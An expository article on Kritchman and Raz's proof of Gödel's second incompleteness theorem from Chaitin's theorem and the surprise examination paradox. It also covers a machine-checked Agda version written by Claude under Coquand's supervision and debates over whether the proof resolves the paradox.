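# Kritchman and Raz's proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from the surprise examination paradox

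## The surprise examination, Gödel's theorem and Chaitin's theorem

The Kritchman–Raz proof is a short proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent mathematical theory strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Kritchman and Raz (2010) published it in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, in the December 2010 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. The proof combines a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's about the lengths of computer programs with a pattern of reasoning from a puzzle about a teacher who announces a surprise exam. The second half of the paper proposes that Gödel's theorem explains what goes wrong in the puzzle.

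### The surprise examination

A teacher tells a class that there will be an exam next week, on some day from Monday to Friday, and that the students will not be able to know which day it is until that day comes. The students reason backward from Friday. If the exam were on Friday, they would know by Thursday night, because no other day would be left, so they rule out Friday. If it were on Thursday, they would know by Wednesday night, because Friday is already ruled out, so they rule out Thursday too. They rule out Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday in the same way and conclude that a surprise exam is impossible. The teacher then gives the exam on Wednesday, and the students are surprised.

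So the announcement seems to have been true, although each step of the argument against it looked fine. Chow (1998), in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox*, thinks the earliest version was probably Lennart Ekbom's, about a surprise drill. Chow also notes that most people who meet the puzzle find the mistake obvious, yet nearly a hundred papers had failed to produce a consensus on what it is. Kritchman and Raz's 2010 proof does not depend on settling that dispute, because it uses only the paradox's pattern of elimination, in which ruling out one case makes it possible to rule out the next.

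### Gödel's two theorems

Let T be a formal theory that can prove basic facts of arithmetic and whose axioms and rules are explicit enough for a computer program to check proofs in T. Examples are Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all their work. T is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, T is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1.

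The sentences of Peano arithmetic are about numbers, not about proofs. Gödel got around this by coding every sentence and every proof as a number, much as any text file is already one long binary number. The relation "w is a proof of A" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. Pr_T(A) is the arithmetical sentence stating that T has a proof of A, and Con(T) is the sentence stating that T has no proof of 0 = 1. With this notation the two theorems are:

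- First incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, there is a sentence that T neither proves nor disproves.
- Second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

Gödel began with the liar paradox, "this statement is false", and put unprovability in the place of falsehood. His coding yields a sentence G that is equivalent, provably in T, to "G has no proof in T". Suppose T proved G. T can verify any concrete proof, so T would also prove Pr_T(G). But G is equivalent to the denial of Pr_T(G), so T would prove that denial as well, and T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. Since this is exactly what G states, G is true. (Showing that T does not disprove G either takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, or a modified sentence that J. Barkley Rosser found later.)

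The argument in the last paragraph is elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, and T is strong enough to reproduce it. So T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not do. A consistent T therefore cannot prove Con(T), which is the second theorem. The argument works because G is a single sentence fixed in advance.

### Berry's paradox and Kolmogorov complexity

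Chaitin's proof of the first theorem, published in 1971, starts from a different paradox, the Berry paradox. According to Chaitin's 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Bertrand Russell published the paradox and credited it in a footnote to a Mr G. G. Berry. Kritchman and Raz use the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". Only finitely many phrases have ten words or fewer, so some positive integers have no definition that short, and one of these is the smallest. But the phrase has ten words, and it defines that integer.

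Chaitin recalls that when he telephoned Gödel in 1974 to describe the new proof, Gödel replied, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use." That is a fair comment on the first theorem, but the choice of paradox matters a good deal for the second.

The problem with Berry's phrase is that "definable" has no exact meaning in English. Chaitin replaced English phrases with computer programs. For a fixed programming language, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a number x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A number made of a million sevens has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A number whose million digits came from rolls of a fair ten-sided die almost certainly has no program much shorter than a list of its digits.

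Whenever K(x) ≤ L is true, T can prove it. Some program of at most L bits outputs x, and the proof consists of that program's run, written out step by step until it stops.

A simple count shows that some numbers must have high complexity. There are at most 2^(L+1) programs of L bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one number. There are 2^(L+1) + 1 integers from 0 to 2^(L+1), so at least one of them has K(x) > L, but the count does not show which one.

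### Chaitin's theorem

Chaitin's theorem states that there is a number L, depending on T and on the programming language, such that if T is consistent, it does not prove "K(x) > L" for any specific number x. From here on, L denotes such a number, and a number x is complex if K(x) > L.

The proof describes a program that goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a valid proof in T of a statement of the form "K(x) > L" for some specific number x. When it finds the first such proof, it prints that x and stops.

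The length of this program is what matters. It contains a proof checker and some code for looping and printing, and none of that gets longer when L gets larger. It also has to contain L itself, which takes about log₂ L binary digits. The total is a constant plus log L. Because log L grows far more slowly than L, a large enough L satisfies

length of the proof checker + number of digits of L + overhead < L.

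Suppose the checker and the overhead come to 5,000 bits. Then L = 5,014 works. The number 5,014 has 13 digits in binary, so the whole program has 5,013 bits, one fewer than L.

Suppose T did prove "K(x) > 5,014" for some x. The search would eventually reach the first such proof and print the number z that the proof is about. A program of 5,013 bits would then output z, so K(z) would be at most 5,013 and the statement T proved about z would be false. T could also prove that K(z) ≤ 5,014 by tracing the program's run, so it would prove both a statement and its denial. So if T is consistent, no such proof exists, and the program searches forever without printing anything.

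The number z differs slightly from Berry's number. Shen (2011), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language*, points out that z is the first number in the list of proofs to be proved highly complex, rather than the smallest number of high complexity. This change is essential because a program can recognise a proof but has no general way of recognising a complex number.

The search might also take an absurdly long time, but that doesn't matter, because K(x) measures the length of a program in bits, not its running time. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, calls this the key to the argument. Coquand had the AI model Claude write a computer-checked version of the theorem in the proof language Agda. This version is more concrete because it supplies an explicit function that turns any proof of "K(x) > L" into a proof of 0 = 1.

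*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an example that shows how odd the result is. Suppose the limit for ZFC is 5,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^5001 programs of 5,000 bits or less, but 2^6000 strings of 6,000 bits, so the chance that a string made by flipping a coin 6,000 times has complexity 5,000 or less is below 1 in 2^999. Yet ZFC cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above 5,000.

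### How large L is

Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, calls L the "complexity barrier" and asks how high it is for a reasonable language and theory. By the inequality above, L only has to be a little larger than the proof-searching program. Baez asked a programmer friend, Bruce Smith, to guess the size of that program for Peano arithmetic in C. Smith objected that C programs presuppose a machine of some fixed finite size, but thought a language like Python would work. He thought the hardest part would be checking proofs, which would take a few dozen rules of a few lines each. The whole program would be a few hundred lines, or a few thousand bytes after simple compression, so L would also be a few thousand bytes.

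This is an informed guess, but it roughly agrees with a figure from Chaitin (1994), who did write the programs. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, he used a purpose-built version of LISP and found that a theory whose axioms take N bits to encode cannot prove that any specific object has complexity above N + 2,359 bits.

For comparison, Baez points to a program of under 4 kilobytes that generates an animated film of an alien planet, though Smith noted that it gets some help from the operating system and graphics drivers. If the estimate of L is right, ordinary mathematics cannot prove that any particular film, book or data set needs a program longer than a few kilobytes to generate it. Baez gives the example of a video of the whole history of the universe that ends with someone writing the program that generated the video.

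Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that L does not measure how powerful T is, although Chaitin encouraged that reading. Raatikainen measures complexity by a program's code number instead of its length in bits, and looks at the smallest bound that works for a given theory. Renumbering the programs so that the proof-searching program gets the number 0 makes the smallest bound zero, even for ZFC. Giving the low numbers to programs that obviously never print anything can make the bound as large as one likes.

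Raatikainen grants that these numberings are contrived, and Baez also concedes that strange choices can raise or lower L at will. But another of Raatikainen's examples does not rely on a strange numbering. It starts with a very weak arithmetic and adds finitely many true axioms, each stating that a certain program never halts. With the right choice of axioms, the resulting theory has the same smallest bound as second-order arithmetic, in which one can develop all of ordinary mathematics, even though it is far weaker. The size of L therefore depends at least as much on programs and their coding as on T. This does not affect the proof of the second incompleteness theorem, which needs only some L that works, and the inequality provides one.

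### The gap between the two theorems

Chaitin's theorem implies that at least one true sentence of the form "K(x) > L" has no proof in T, because at least one number between 0 and 2^(L+1) is complex and T cannot prove this for any particular number. However, the argument does not identify the unprovable sentence, which prevents it from giving the second theorem directly.

Gödel's last step does not carry over to Chaitin's proof. T can reproduce Chaitin's reasoning, so T proves "if Con(T), then no sentence of the form 'K(x) > L' has a proof in T". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove that all these sentences are unprovable. T also proves, by a count of programs, that at least one of them is true, but this does not produce a contradiction. Gödel's argument reaches a contradiction because T would prove the unprovable sentence G itself, whereas here the argument gives no proof of any particular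 sentence "K(x) > L". Kritchman and Raz identify this as the obstacle, and note that a later proof of the first theorem by George Boolos, also based on Berry's paradox, faces it too.

Makoto Kikuchi had already used Kolmogorov complexity to prove the second incompleteness theorem. The proof, in *Kolmogorov complexity and the second incompleteness theorem* (1995; journal version 1997), uses model theory, the study of the structures in which a theory's axioms hold. A model of Peano arithmetic contains the ordinary numbers and may also contain "nonstandard" numbers larger than all of them.

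Kikuchi supposes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that Con(PA), the sentence stating its consistency, holds in every model. Take any model, and let a be the smallest number that is complex in it. By Chaitin's theorem, it is true in this model that "K(a) > L" is unprovable, and hence that the axiom "K(a) ≤ L" can be added without contradiction. By a standard result, there is then a larger model in which a has a short program. Numbers that had short programs before still have them, because a run that halts in the first model also halts in the larger one. The smallest complex number in the new model is therefore greater than a. Each repetition of the construction increases the smallest complex number again. But counting the programs shows that this number is below a fixed bound in every model, so finitely many repetitions lead to a contradiction.

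This argument proves the second theorem, but Kikuchi notes that it cannot be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system for reasoning about finite objects. It therefore does not directly yield the version of the theorem that such a system can prove. Kritchman and Raz object only that the proof is less intuitive for readers who do not know much model theory. Their own proof is about what T can and cannot prove. They ask how many numbers between 0 and 2^(L+1) are complex, rather than which ones. They call this count m and rule out its possible values one after another, as the students rule out the days of the week.

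## The proof, step by step

As before, m is the number of complex numbers (those with K(x) > L) from 0 to 2^(L+1). T proves m ≥ 1 by a counting argument, and it proves m ≤ 2^(L+1) + 1 because that is the size of the range. Kritchman and Raz show that if T also proved Con(T), it would prove m ≥ 2, then m ≥ 3, and so on until the lower bound exceeded the upper bound.

A number is simple if it is not complex, and a program is short if it has at most L bits. The proof relies on a difference in what T can prove about the two kinds of number. For each simple number, T can prove that it is simple by running a short program that outputs it. But if T is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular complex number is complex.

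Running all the short programs and crossing off every number they print does not by itself get around this, because we can't tell when to stop. Some programs run forever and others run for a very long time before they print anything, so a number still on the list may be complex, or its program may just be slow. Steve Landsburg makes this point in the comments on *The Big Surprise*, a post on the blog The Big Questions. A lower bound on m removes the difficulty in one case. If T has proved that at least i numbers are complex, and only i numbers are left on the list, then all i of them are complex.

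### A case with four numbers

Suppose the range contains only 0, 1, 2 and 3, and there are only three short programs. Then T proves that at least one of these four numbers is complex. Suppose also that T proves Con(T). Then, by Chaitin's theorem, T proves that it has no proof of "K(x) > L" for any of the four. We now consider the possible values of m in order.

- **m = 1.** Say 2 is the only complex number. Then 0, 1 and 3 have short programs, and T can prove this by running them. T has already proved that at least one of the four is complex, so it can prove that 2 is. Chaitin's theorem forbids such a proof, so m is not 1. T can carry out this whole argument, so T proves m ≥ 2.
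- **m = 2.** Say 1 and 2 are complex. T can prove that 0 and 3 are simple, and it has just proved that at least two numbers are complex, so it can prove that 1 and 2 are. This is forbidden too, so T proves m ≥ 3.
- **m = 3.** Say 0 is the only simple number. T can prove that it is simple, and hence that the other three are complex. So T proves m ≥ 4.
- **m = 4.** There are no programs to run. T has proved that at least four of the four numbers are complex, which already gives a proof that 0 is complex.

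T proves that m is between 1 and 4, but it also rules out each of these values. So a theory that proves Con(T) in this way is inconsistent. The same reasoning works whichever numbers are complex.

The real range is much larger. For L = 5,014, the value in the earlier example, it has 2^5015 + 1 members, a number with 1,510 digits, and the elimination takes one round for each member. The resulting proof is too long to write out, but it is finite, which is enough for the theorem.

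### The match with the exam

The number m plays the part of the exam day, with the days in reverse order:

| Surprise exam | Proof |
| --- | --- |
| There will be an exam | m ≥ 1 |
| The exam is on Friday, the last day | m = 1 |
| The exam is on Thursday | m = 2 |
| The students know the day in advance | T proves "K(x) > L" for a particular x |
| The exam will be a surprise | T has no such proof |

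If m were 1, only one number would be left, just as only one day is left on Thursday night, so T could prove which number is complex. T can rule out m = 2 only after it has proved m ≥ 2, just as the students can rule out Thursday only after they have ruled out Friday.

In *Elements* (2015), the mathematician Edward Nelson shifts the days by one. His m is the number of days left after the exam, so m ≥ 1 means that the exam is not on the last day, and m = 1 means that it is on the second-to-last day.

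The students have only the teacher's word that the exam will be a surprise, whereas in the proof Chaitin's theorem guarantees the surprise if T is consistent.

### The formal proof

The informal argument moves freely between what is true and what T can prove. The formal one keeps them apart with three rules about Pr_T, the Hilbert–Bernays derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves Pr_T(A).
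- **D2.** T proves Pr_T(A) → Pr_T(Pr_T(A)).
- **D3.** T proves Pr_T(A → B) → (Pr_T(A) → Pr_T(B)).

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object that T can check. D2 is D1 stated as a theorem of T. D3 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A gives a proof of B.

Kritchman and Raz also use two facts about complexity. In both, x and y range over the numbers from 0 to 2^(L+1), and T proves the whole statement:

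(1) Con(T) → for every x, not Pr_T(K(x) > L)

(2) for every y, K(y) ≤ L → Pr_T(K(y) ≤ L)

Statement (1) is Chaitin's theorem, proved inside T. Statement (2) is the fact that a true "K(y) ≤ L" always has a proof. T has to prove (2), and its truth alone is not enough, because the argument inside T concerns whichever numbers happen to be simple, without specifying them. D2 and (2) hold for the same reason. Each concerns a search or a program run that succeeds, and T can prove that a record of a successful run is a proof of success.

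Now assume that T proves Con(T). By (1), T then proves that no sentence "K(x) > L" has a proof in T, for any x in the range. The rest is an induction showing that T proves m ≥ i for larger and larger i. The count of programs gives the case i = 1. For the step, assume that T proves m ≥ i, and let r = 2^(L+1) + 1 − i, which is how many simple numbers there would be if m were exactly i. T can then reason as follows:

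1. Suppose m = i. Then there are r different simple numbers y₁, …, yᵣ in the range.
2. By (2), each of the statements "K(yⱼ) ≤ L" has a proof in T.
3. If at least i numbers are complex and y₁, …, yᵣ are simple, then every other number x in the range is complex, because there is no room for another simple one. T proves this for every choice of the numbers. By D1 and D3, a proof of "m ≥ i" together with proofs of all the statements "K(yⱼ) ≤ L" therefore yields a proof of "K(x) > L".
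4. T does prove m ≥ i, so by D1 it proves Pr_T(m ≥ i). Hence, if m = i, there is an x for which "K(x) > L" has a proof in T.
5. By Con(T) and (1), there is no such x. So m is not i.
6. Since m ≥ i, it follows that m ≥ i + 1.

The proof uses Con(T) only in step 5, once in each round. After 2^(L+1) + 1 rounds, T proves m ≥ 2^(L+1) + 2, which contradicts the upper bound, so T is inconsistent. The induction takes place outside T. It shows that T proves each statement "m ≥ i" separately, and there are only finitely many of these statements because L is fixed.

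The program in Chaitin's proof may have to go through exponentially many texts before it finds the proof it is searching for, so T must also be able to prove that exponentiation always gives a result. Peano arithmetic and ZFC prove this, but some weaker arithmetics do not. Nelson credits Robert Solovay with noticing this requirement.

### Where the argument stops without Con(T)

Suppose now that T does not prove Con(T). In the first round, steps 1 to 4 still work, so T proves that if m = 1, it has a proof of "K(x) > L" for some x. Combined with (1), this gives only

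Con(T) → m ≥ 2.

The second round needs a proof of "m ≥ 2" itself, because step 4 uses Pr_T(m ≥ 2). If T proves only the conditional statement, it can rule out all but two numbers and prove that *if T is consistent*, the remaining two are complex. Chaitin's theorem does not forbid such a proof. Landsburg gives this answer on The Big Questions to a reader who asked why the argument doesn't show that arithmetic is inconsistent.

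This is easy to lose in an informal account. Baez rules out one complex number, then two, and so on, adding "At least, not if math is consistent" each time. That is right for the first elimination, but the second needs more than consistency. It needs T to have *proved* the result of the first. If consistency were enough in every round, the argument would refute the consistency of arithmetic altogether. (Baez does warn that the summary is sloppy and leaves the fine print to the reader.)

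Adding Con(T) to T as an axiom extends the argument by only one step. T + Con(T) proves m ≥ 2. But if L is large enough to serve as a Chaitin bound for both theories, T + Con(T) would need to prove its own consistency to rule out m = 2, and that is a stronger statement than Con(T).

The number 2 has no special role here. Kritchman and Raz use a loose upper bound on the number of programs. Nelson notes that there are strictly fewer than 2^(L+1) of them, which already gives m ≥ 2 for Kritchman and Raz's range. T can probably prove a larger lower bound on m by proving that certain short programs never stop, or that two of them print the same number. But if T is consistent, there is a largest i for which it proves m ≥ i. For this i, T proves "if Con(T), then m ≥ i + 1" but does not prove "m ≥ i + 1". One can state the whole proof this way: if T proved Con(T), it would prove m ≥ i + 1, contradicting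 the choice of i.

### Does the proof avoid self-reference?

Nelson calls this a "stunning proof without self-reference or diagonalization". Diagonalization means applying a formula or program to its own code, which is how Gödel built the sentence G. Kritchman and Raz make the more modest claim that self-reference is the main conceptual difficulty in Gödel's proof of the first theorem, and that Chaitin's proof is conceptually simpler.

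Nelson is right in the narrow sense that no sentence in the argument is about its own provability. The sentences "K(x) > L" and "m ≥ i" are about programs and how many numbers they print. Chaitin's search program contains only the number L, and does not contain or inspect its own code.

However, T must still prove statements about its own proofs, which requires a coding of proofs as numbers and the derivability conditions. Shen remarks that the full argument uses the same properties of Peano arithmetic as Gödel's proof. Chaitin's program is also circular in a way, because it is one of the short programs that the statements "K(x) > L" are about, and its output would falsify any such statement whose proof it found. In Coquand's 2026 paper, a passage written by Claude and reviewed by Coquand calls it "the diagonal program".

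*From Tarski to Gödel* (2018) sets a much stricter standard, aiming to avoid "even the slightest smell" of diagonalization, self-reference or circularity. It derives the second incompleteness theorem without self-reference from Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. But the proof of Tarski's theorem is itself self-referential, and the paper concludes that no convincing proof of either theorem yet avoids self-reference. Kritchman and Raz's proof was already eight years old, so the paper implies that it does not meet this standard.

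The proof removes the self-referential sentence, which makes it easier to follow. Nelson also notes that Gödel's argument involves unrestricted proofs, whereas this one involves only specific kinds of proof, of limited complexity. He tried to use that difference to show that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but failed.

### A machine-checked version

The Agda version of Chaitin's theorem that Coquand reported in June 2026 was a step towards a complete machine-checked version of the Kritchman–Raz proof. Claude wrote all the code for this too, under Coquand's supervision. The proof builds on about 50,000 lines of earlier code, also by Claude, that follow Gödel's own approach to the second incompleteness theorem. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes that earlier work.

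The theory T in both is Basic Recursive Arithmetic, a weak system that Alonzo Church presented in lectures in the late 1950s. It has no quantifiers, so its formulas cannot include "there is a number such that" or "for all numbers". Its formulas are equations, combined with "not" and "if … then", and a theorem containing a variable holds for every value of the variable. The formula th(x) ≠ code(0 = 1) expresses consistency, where the function th lists the codes of all theorems. The result is an explicit procedure that turns any derivation of this formula into a derivation of 0 = 1.

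The Agda version does not count complex numbers. It writes programs in base 3, so that the short programs are exactly the numbers below N = 3^(L+1). The range from 0 to N then has one more member than there are short programs. Let S(r) be the statement that the numbers from r to N do not all have short programs. S(0) is true because there are too few programs. Each later stage follows from the one before:

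- Suppose T has proved S(r), and suppose that all the numbers from r + 1 to N have short programs.
- T can prove that they do, by running the programs. Together with S(r), this gives a proof that r has no short program.
- Chaitin's theorem turns that proof into a proof of 0 = 1, which contradicts Con(T). So the supposition is false, and S(r + 1) holds.

At S(N + 1) no numbers are left, so the statement is absurd. As in the original proof, each round uses Con(T) once. But a round now removes one particular number, in a fixed order, whereas each round of Kritchman and Raz's proof must cover every possible set of i complex numbers.

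The hard part was justifying the claim that T can run a program and record the result, which the informal proof covers in a phrase. Peano arithmetic can state that a program stops after *some* number of steps, but Basic Recursive Arithmetic cannot express "some", so the proof has to supply a formula that gives enough steps for every input. The system also cannot define a single function that evaluates all of its programs, because such a function would grow too fast. Without any suggestion, Claude wrote a machine that runs programs one small step at a time, but could not work out how many steps to allow. Coquand suggested a method due to Gandy and Howard, which builds, alongside each function, a second function that bounds its running time. Claude finished the proof with only that hint.

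A machine check guarantees that a proof establishes the statement given to the machine, but somebody still has to make sure the statement is the right one. This was a problem in the earlier project. Coquand first had Claude work from a published paper that contained a false theorem, and after several days Claude claimed a version of Gödel's result that had very little to do with the original. Later Claude accepted a description of th that allowed the function to list non-theorems as well as theorems, which made the second incompleteness theorem trivial to prove. The surprise-exam version has the same short final statement as the corrected proof, so a reader can check it by eye.

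Coquand thinks the argument in this form is closer to the paradox of the heap than to the surprise exam. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so it seems that one could take away every grain and still have a heap. Here the range from 0 to N is the heap, and each stage removes one number. The comparison fits these stages well but fits Kritchman and Raz's original less well, because the original proof works through the possible values of an unknown m inside T, much as the students work through the possible days. The heap paradox also depends on a vague word, whereas every S(r) is exact and each step to the next stage has a clear requirement, a proof of Con(T).

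## Does the theorem resolve the paradox?

Kritchman and Raz think the students in the paradox tacitly assume that they can prove the consistency of the theory they are reasoning in. To test this idea, we need to formalize the teacher's announcement, in particular the claim that the students will not know the day of the exam.

One standard approach, which goes back to R. Shaw in 1958 and Frederic Fitch in 1964, replaces "know" with "can prove". Chow explains that if the students may use only the fact that there will be an exam during the week, they can rule out Friday but not Thursday. To rule out Thursday, they would have to use the fact that a Friday exam would break the teacher's promise, but the promise is not one of their premises. So their argument needs an announcement that refers to itself: "There will be an exam next week, and you will not be able to prove its date in advance *from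 this announcement*."

Shaw blamed the paradox on the self-reference. But Gödel's method for building the sentence G also builds sentences of this kind, so self-reference alone can't be the mistake. (It does mean that the proposed resolution brings back the type of sentence that the Kritchman–Raz proof managed to avoid.)

### An announcement that refutes itself

Let d be the day of the exam, from 1 for Monday to 5 for Friday. Call the first formal announcement S₀, and let T + S₀ be the theory T with S₀ as an extra axiom. S₀ states that:

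- d is one of the numbers 1 to 5, and
- for each day i, if T + S₀ proves "if d ≥ i, then d = i", then d is not i.

The condition d ≥ i is what the students have learned by the night before day i, when no exam has yet taken place.

With this announcement, the elimination rules out every day. A number from 1 to 5 that is at least 5 must be 5, so T + S₀ proves "if d ≥ 5, then d = 5". By D1, T also proves that this proof exists. The second part of S₀ then gives d ≠ 5. Now T + S₀ proves d ≤ 4, and the same steps rule out Thursday, then Wednesday, Tuesday and Monday. So S₀ contradicts itself, and T proves that it is false. This argument never uses Con(T). In the proof about Kolmogorov complexity, Con(T) guaranteed the surprise, but here S₀ asserts it.

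Fitch's own version has a two-day week. Breitner (2025), in *The Surprise Paradox*, reproduced it in the proof checker Isabelle, building on Lawrence Paulson's formalisation of Gödel's theorems, and the checked steps follow Fitch's closely. A sentence like S₀ is therefore certainly refutable, but it may not be what the teacher said, because S₀ is false whichever day the exam takes place, including the Wednesday when it surprises everyone.

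Chow answers on Fitch's behalf that the students' argument works only if they read the announcement as something like S₀. The Wednesday exam confirms a different claim, perhaps that the students will *feel* surprised, and that claim does not support the elimination.

Kritchman and Raz have another objection to S₀. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the students can use S₀ on Tuesday night to prove that the exam is on Wednesday, and also that it is on Thursday. It would be odd to say that they *know* it is on Wednesday. So provability from S₀ is not knowledge, although S₀ was meant to replace knowledge with provability.

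S₀ gives the students unlimited powers of reasoning, but limiting those powers does not remove the problem. Suppose one student is a program that each evening checks every proof in Peano arithmetic up to N symbols long, and the teacher predicts only that this program will not find a proof of the date from the announcement. The elimination argument is fairly short, so if N is large enough, the program finds it on the first evening and the prediction is false. But the program also finds a proof for every other day, so the complaint about S₀ applies here too.

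### The revised announcement

Kritchman and Raz therefore change the definition of knowledge. The students know that the exam is tomorrow only if they can prove that it is tomorrow and cannot prove that it is on any other day. The revised announcement S states that:

- d is one of the numbers 1 to 5, and
- for each day i, if T + S proves "if d ≥ i, then d = i", and does not prove "if d ≥ i, then d = j" for any other day j, then d is not i.

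The students start with Friday again. As before, T + S proves "if d ≥ 5, then d = 5". But to conclude that d ≠ 5 they now also need to know that T + S does not prove a second day, and an inconsistent theory would prove every day. So they get only

Con(T + S) → d ≠ 5.

To rule out Thursday, the students need a proof of "if d ≥ 4, then d = 4", but they have only proved "if Con(T + S) and d ≥ 4, then d = 4". They cannot remove the condition Con(T + S), because by the second incompleteness theorem T + S cannot prove it unless T + S is inconsistent. The elimination therefore stops after its first step, just as the proof about numbers with high Kolmogorov complexity stops at "Con(T) → m ≥ 2" if Con(T) cannot be assumed.

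Kritchman and Raz conclude that the exam can be on any day except Friday. They note that S is equivalent to one of several sentences that Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses suggested in 1986. Halpern and Moses analysed that sentence without Gödel's theorem, so Kritchman and Raz's new contribution is their diagnosis of the paradox.

Kritchman and Raz state without proof that T + S proves a second day exactly when T + S is inconsistent. This is not obvious for Friday. The statements "if d ≥ 5, then d = 5" and "if d ≥ 5, then d = 4" do not contradict each other. Together they imply only that d is not 5, which does not seem to make T + S inconsistent.

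### A two-day week

The claim is right, and we can see why using a week with only Monday (d = 1) and Tuesday (d = 2). The claim depends on treating d as an unspecified constant, meaning that T has no axioms about d. Any proof in T about d therefore remains a proof if we replace d with 2 throughout.

With two days, S simplifies to three conditions:

- d is 1 or 2.
- **Monday condition:** if T + S proves d = 1 and does not prove d = 2, then d ≠ 1.
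- **Tuesday condition:** if T + S does not prove d = 1, then d ≠ 2.

The Tuesday condition is shorter because T + S always proves "if d ≥ 2, then d = 2", and because the only competing statement, "if d ≥ 2, then d = 1", is equivalent to d = 1.

Can the students prove from S that the exam is on Monday? Suppose they can.

1. T + S proves d = 1, and T can check this proof. So T proves that the "if" part of the Tuesday condition is false, which means that a Tuesday exam would satisfy S. In other words, T proves "if d = 2, then S".
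2. Since T + S proves d = 1, T also proves "if d = 2, then not S".
3. So T proves d ≠ 2. But T has no axioms about d, so it also proves 2 ≠ 2, and T is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, T + S does not prove d = 1. T + S is therefore also consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including d = 1. This settles the doubtful step for the two-day week. If the exam is on Tuesday, a proof of the wrong day would be a proof of d = 1, which exists only if T is inconsistent.

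The assumption about d matters here. If T had d = 1 as an axiom, T + S could be consistent and still prove both "if d ≥ 2, then d = 2" and "if d ≥ 2, then d = 1", since d ≥ 2 would never hold.

Now assume that T is consistent, and consider the two possible days:

- **The exam is on Monday.** T + S does not prove d = 1, so the Monday condition holds. The Tuesday condition holds because d is not 2. So S is true, and on Sunday night the students cannot prove that the exam is the next day.
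- **The exam is on Tuesday.** T + S does not prove d = 1, so the Tuesday condition requires d ≠ 2. But d is 2, so S is false.

T can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves that S is equivalent to "either d = 1, or d = 2 and T is inconsistent", which has no self-reference. The students could conclude that the exam is on Monday if they could prove Con(T). But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), and S does not supply a proof.

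### Is this what the teacher meant?

The two-day week also shows that S can be true without the exam surprising the students, which makes the proposal unconvincing. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, even though ZFC can't prove it. Students who share that belief and accept S will correctly conclude on Sunday night that the exam is on Monday, so it won't surprise them. S is still true, because it concerns only what T + S proves. Similarly, if there has been no exam by Wednesday night in a five-day week, students who trust T will rule out Friday and expect the exam on Thursday.

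One could add Con(T) to the students' axioms and rewrite S to refer to the stronger theory. By the same argument, the students still cannot prove that the exam is on Monday, but anyone who trusts the stronger theory will expect it on Monday. So S guarantees surprise only in the technical sense that the students cannot prove the date in advance, whereas a teacher who promises a surprise exam means that the class will not expect it.

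How much this counts against the proposal depends on what a resolution has to do. Chow divides the task into two steps, stating the argument exactly and then finding the fault in it. Several formal versions may capture a puzzle reasonably well, and choosing between them is partly a matter of opinion, though a variation on the story can show that one is inadequate. Kritchman and Raz have resolved one version of the paradox by this standard, because S is exact, a Wednesday exam makes it true, and the students' argument from it relies on an assumption they cannot prove.

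Their version also handles a variation by the philosopher Roy Sorensen that some other accounts cannot. Five students stand in a line, each with a star on their back, and the one with the gold star must take the exam. Each student sees only the backs of those ahead. If the last student had the gold star, they would see four silver stars and know the answer, and the elimination starts from there. This story does not depend on the passing of time, so the students' assumptions about what they will remember later cannot be to blame. S does not refer to time either. A student in position i who sees only silver stars knows that d ≥ i, and the analysis is the same as before.

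A one-day week causes more trouble for the provability reading. The teacher now announces, "There will be an exam tomorrow, but you do not know that." There is no other day on which the students could prove the exam will be held, so the extra condition in S has no effect, and S is again a contradiction. Chow compares this announcement to "It is raining but John Doe does not know that it is raining", which can be true although John Doe can never know it. The provability reading misses the possibility that the one-day announcement is true in the same way, because students who can't decide what to make of it may fail to know that there will be an exam.

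Some accounts start from cases like this one, and Chow calls them epistemological because they work with knowledge and belief instead of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, W. V. O. Quine argued in 1953 that the elimination refutes only the supposition that the students *know* the announcement to be true. The announcement can still be true, and an exam on any day would be unforeseen. But teachers' announcements normally do give students knowledge, so this view needs an argument for why this one would not. Chow describes a more formal account, in which plausible rules about knowledge contradict the assumption that the students know they will still know the announcement later in the week. He thinks it is enough to point out the conflict, without deciding which assumption to give up.

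There is also evidence that the paradox does not need Gödel's theorem. Dietzfelbinger (2026), in *Dismantling the Surprise Test “Paradox”*, keeps the idea that surprise is unprovability but replaces arithmetic with propositional logic. The six possibilities are an exam on one of the five days or no exam, and the students' knowledge is a set of axioms about them. If those axioms imply that there will be an exam and that it will be a surprise relative to the same axioms, they are inconsistent. So the familiar contradiction appears in a system where anyone can check consistency by going through six cases. Kritchman and Raz's extra condition would not remove the contradiction, because it makes no difference when the axioms are consistent.

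Dietzfelbinger instead places the mistake in the students' step from "the teacher *did not* choose Friday" to "the teacher *could not* have chosen Friday", which they then use as an axiom. Similarly, a chess player who correctly announces mate in one move still has other legal moves, and the opponent cannot prove that the player won't make one of them. If the rules guarantee an exam, this analysis allows a surprise on any day except Friday, which is also Kritchman and Raz's answer. The two explanations otherwise have little in common, so the plausibility of this answer is not much evidence for the explanation based on consistency.

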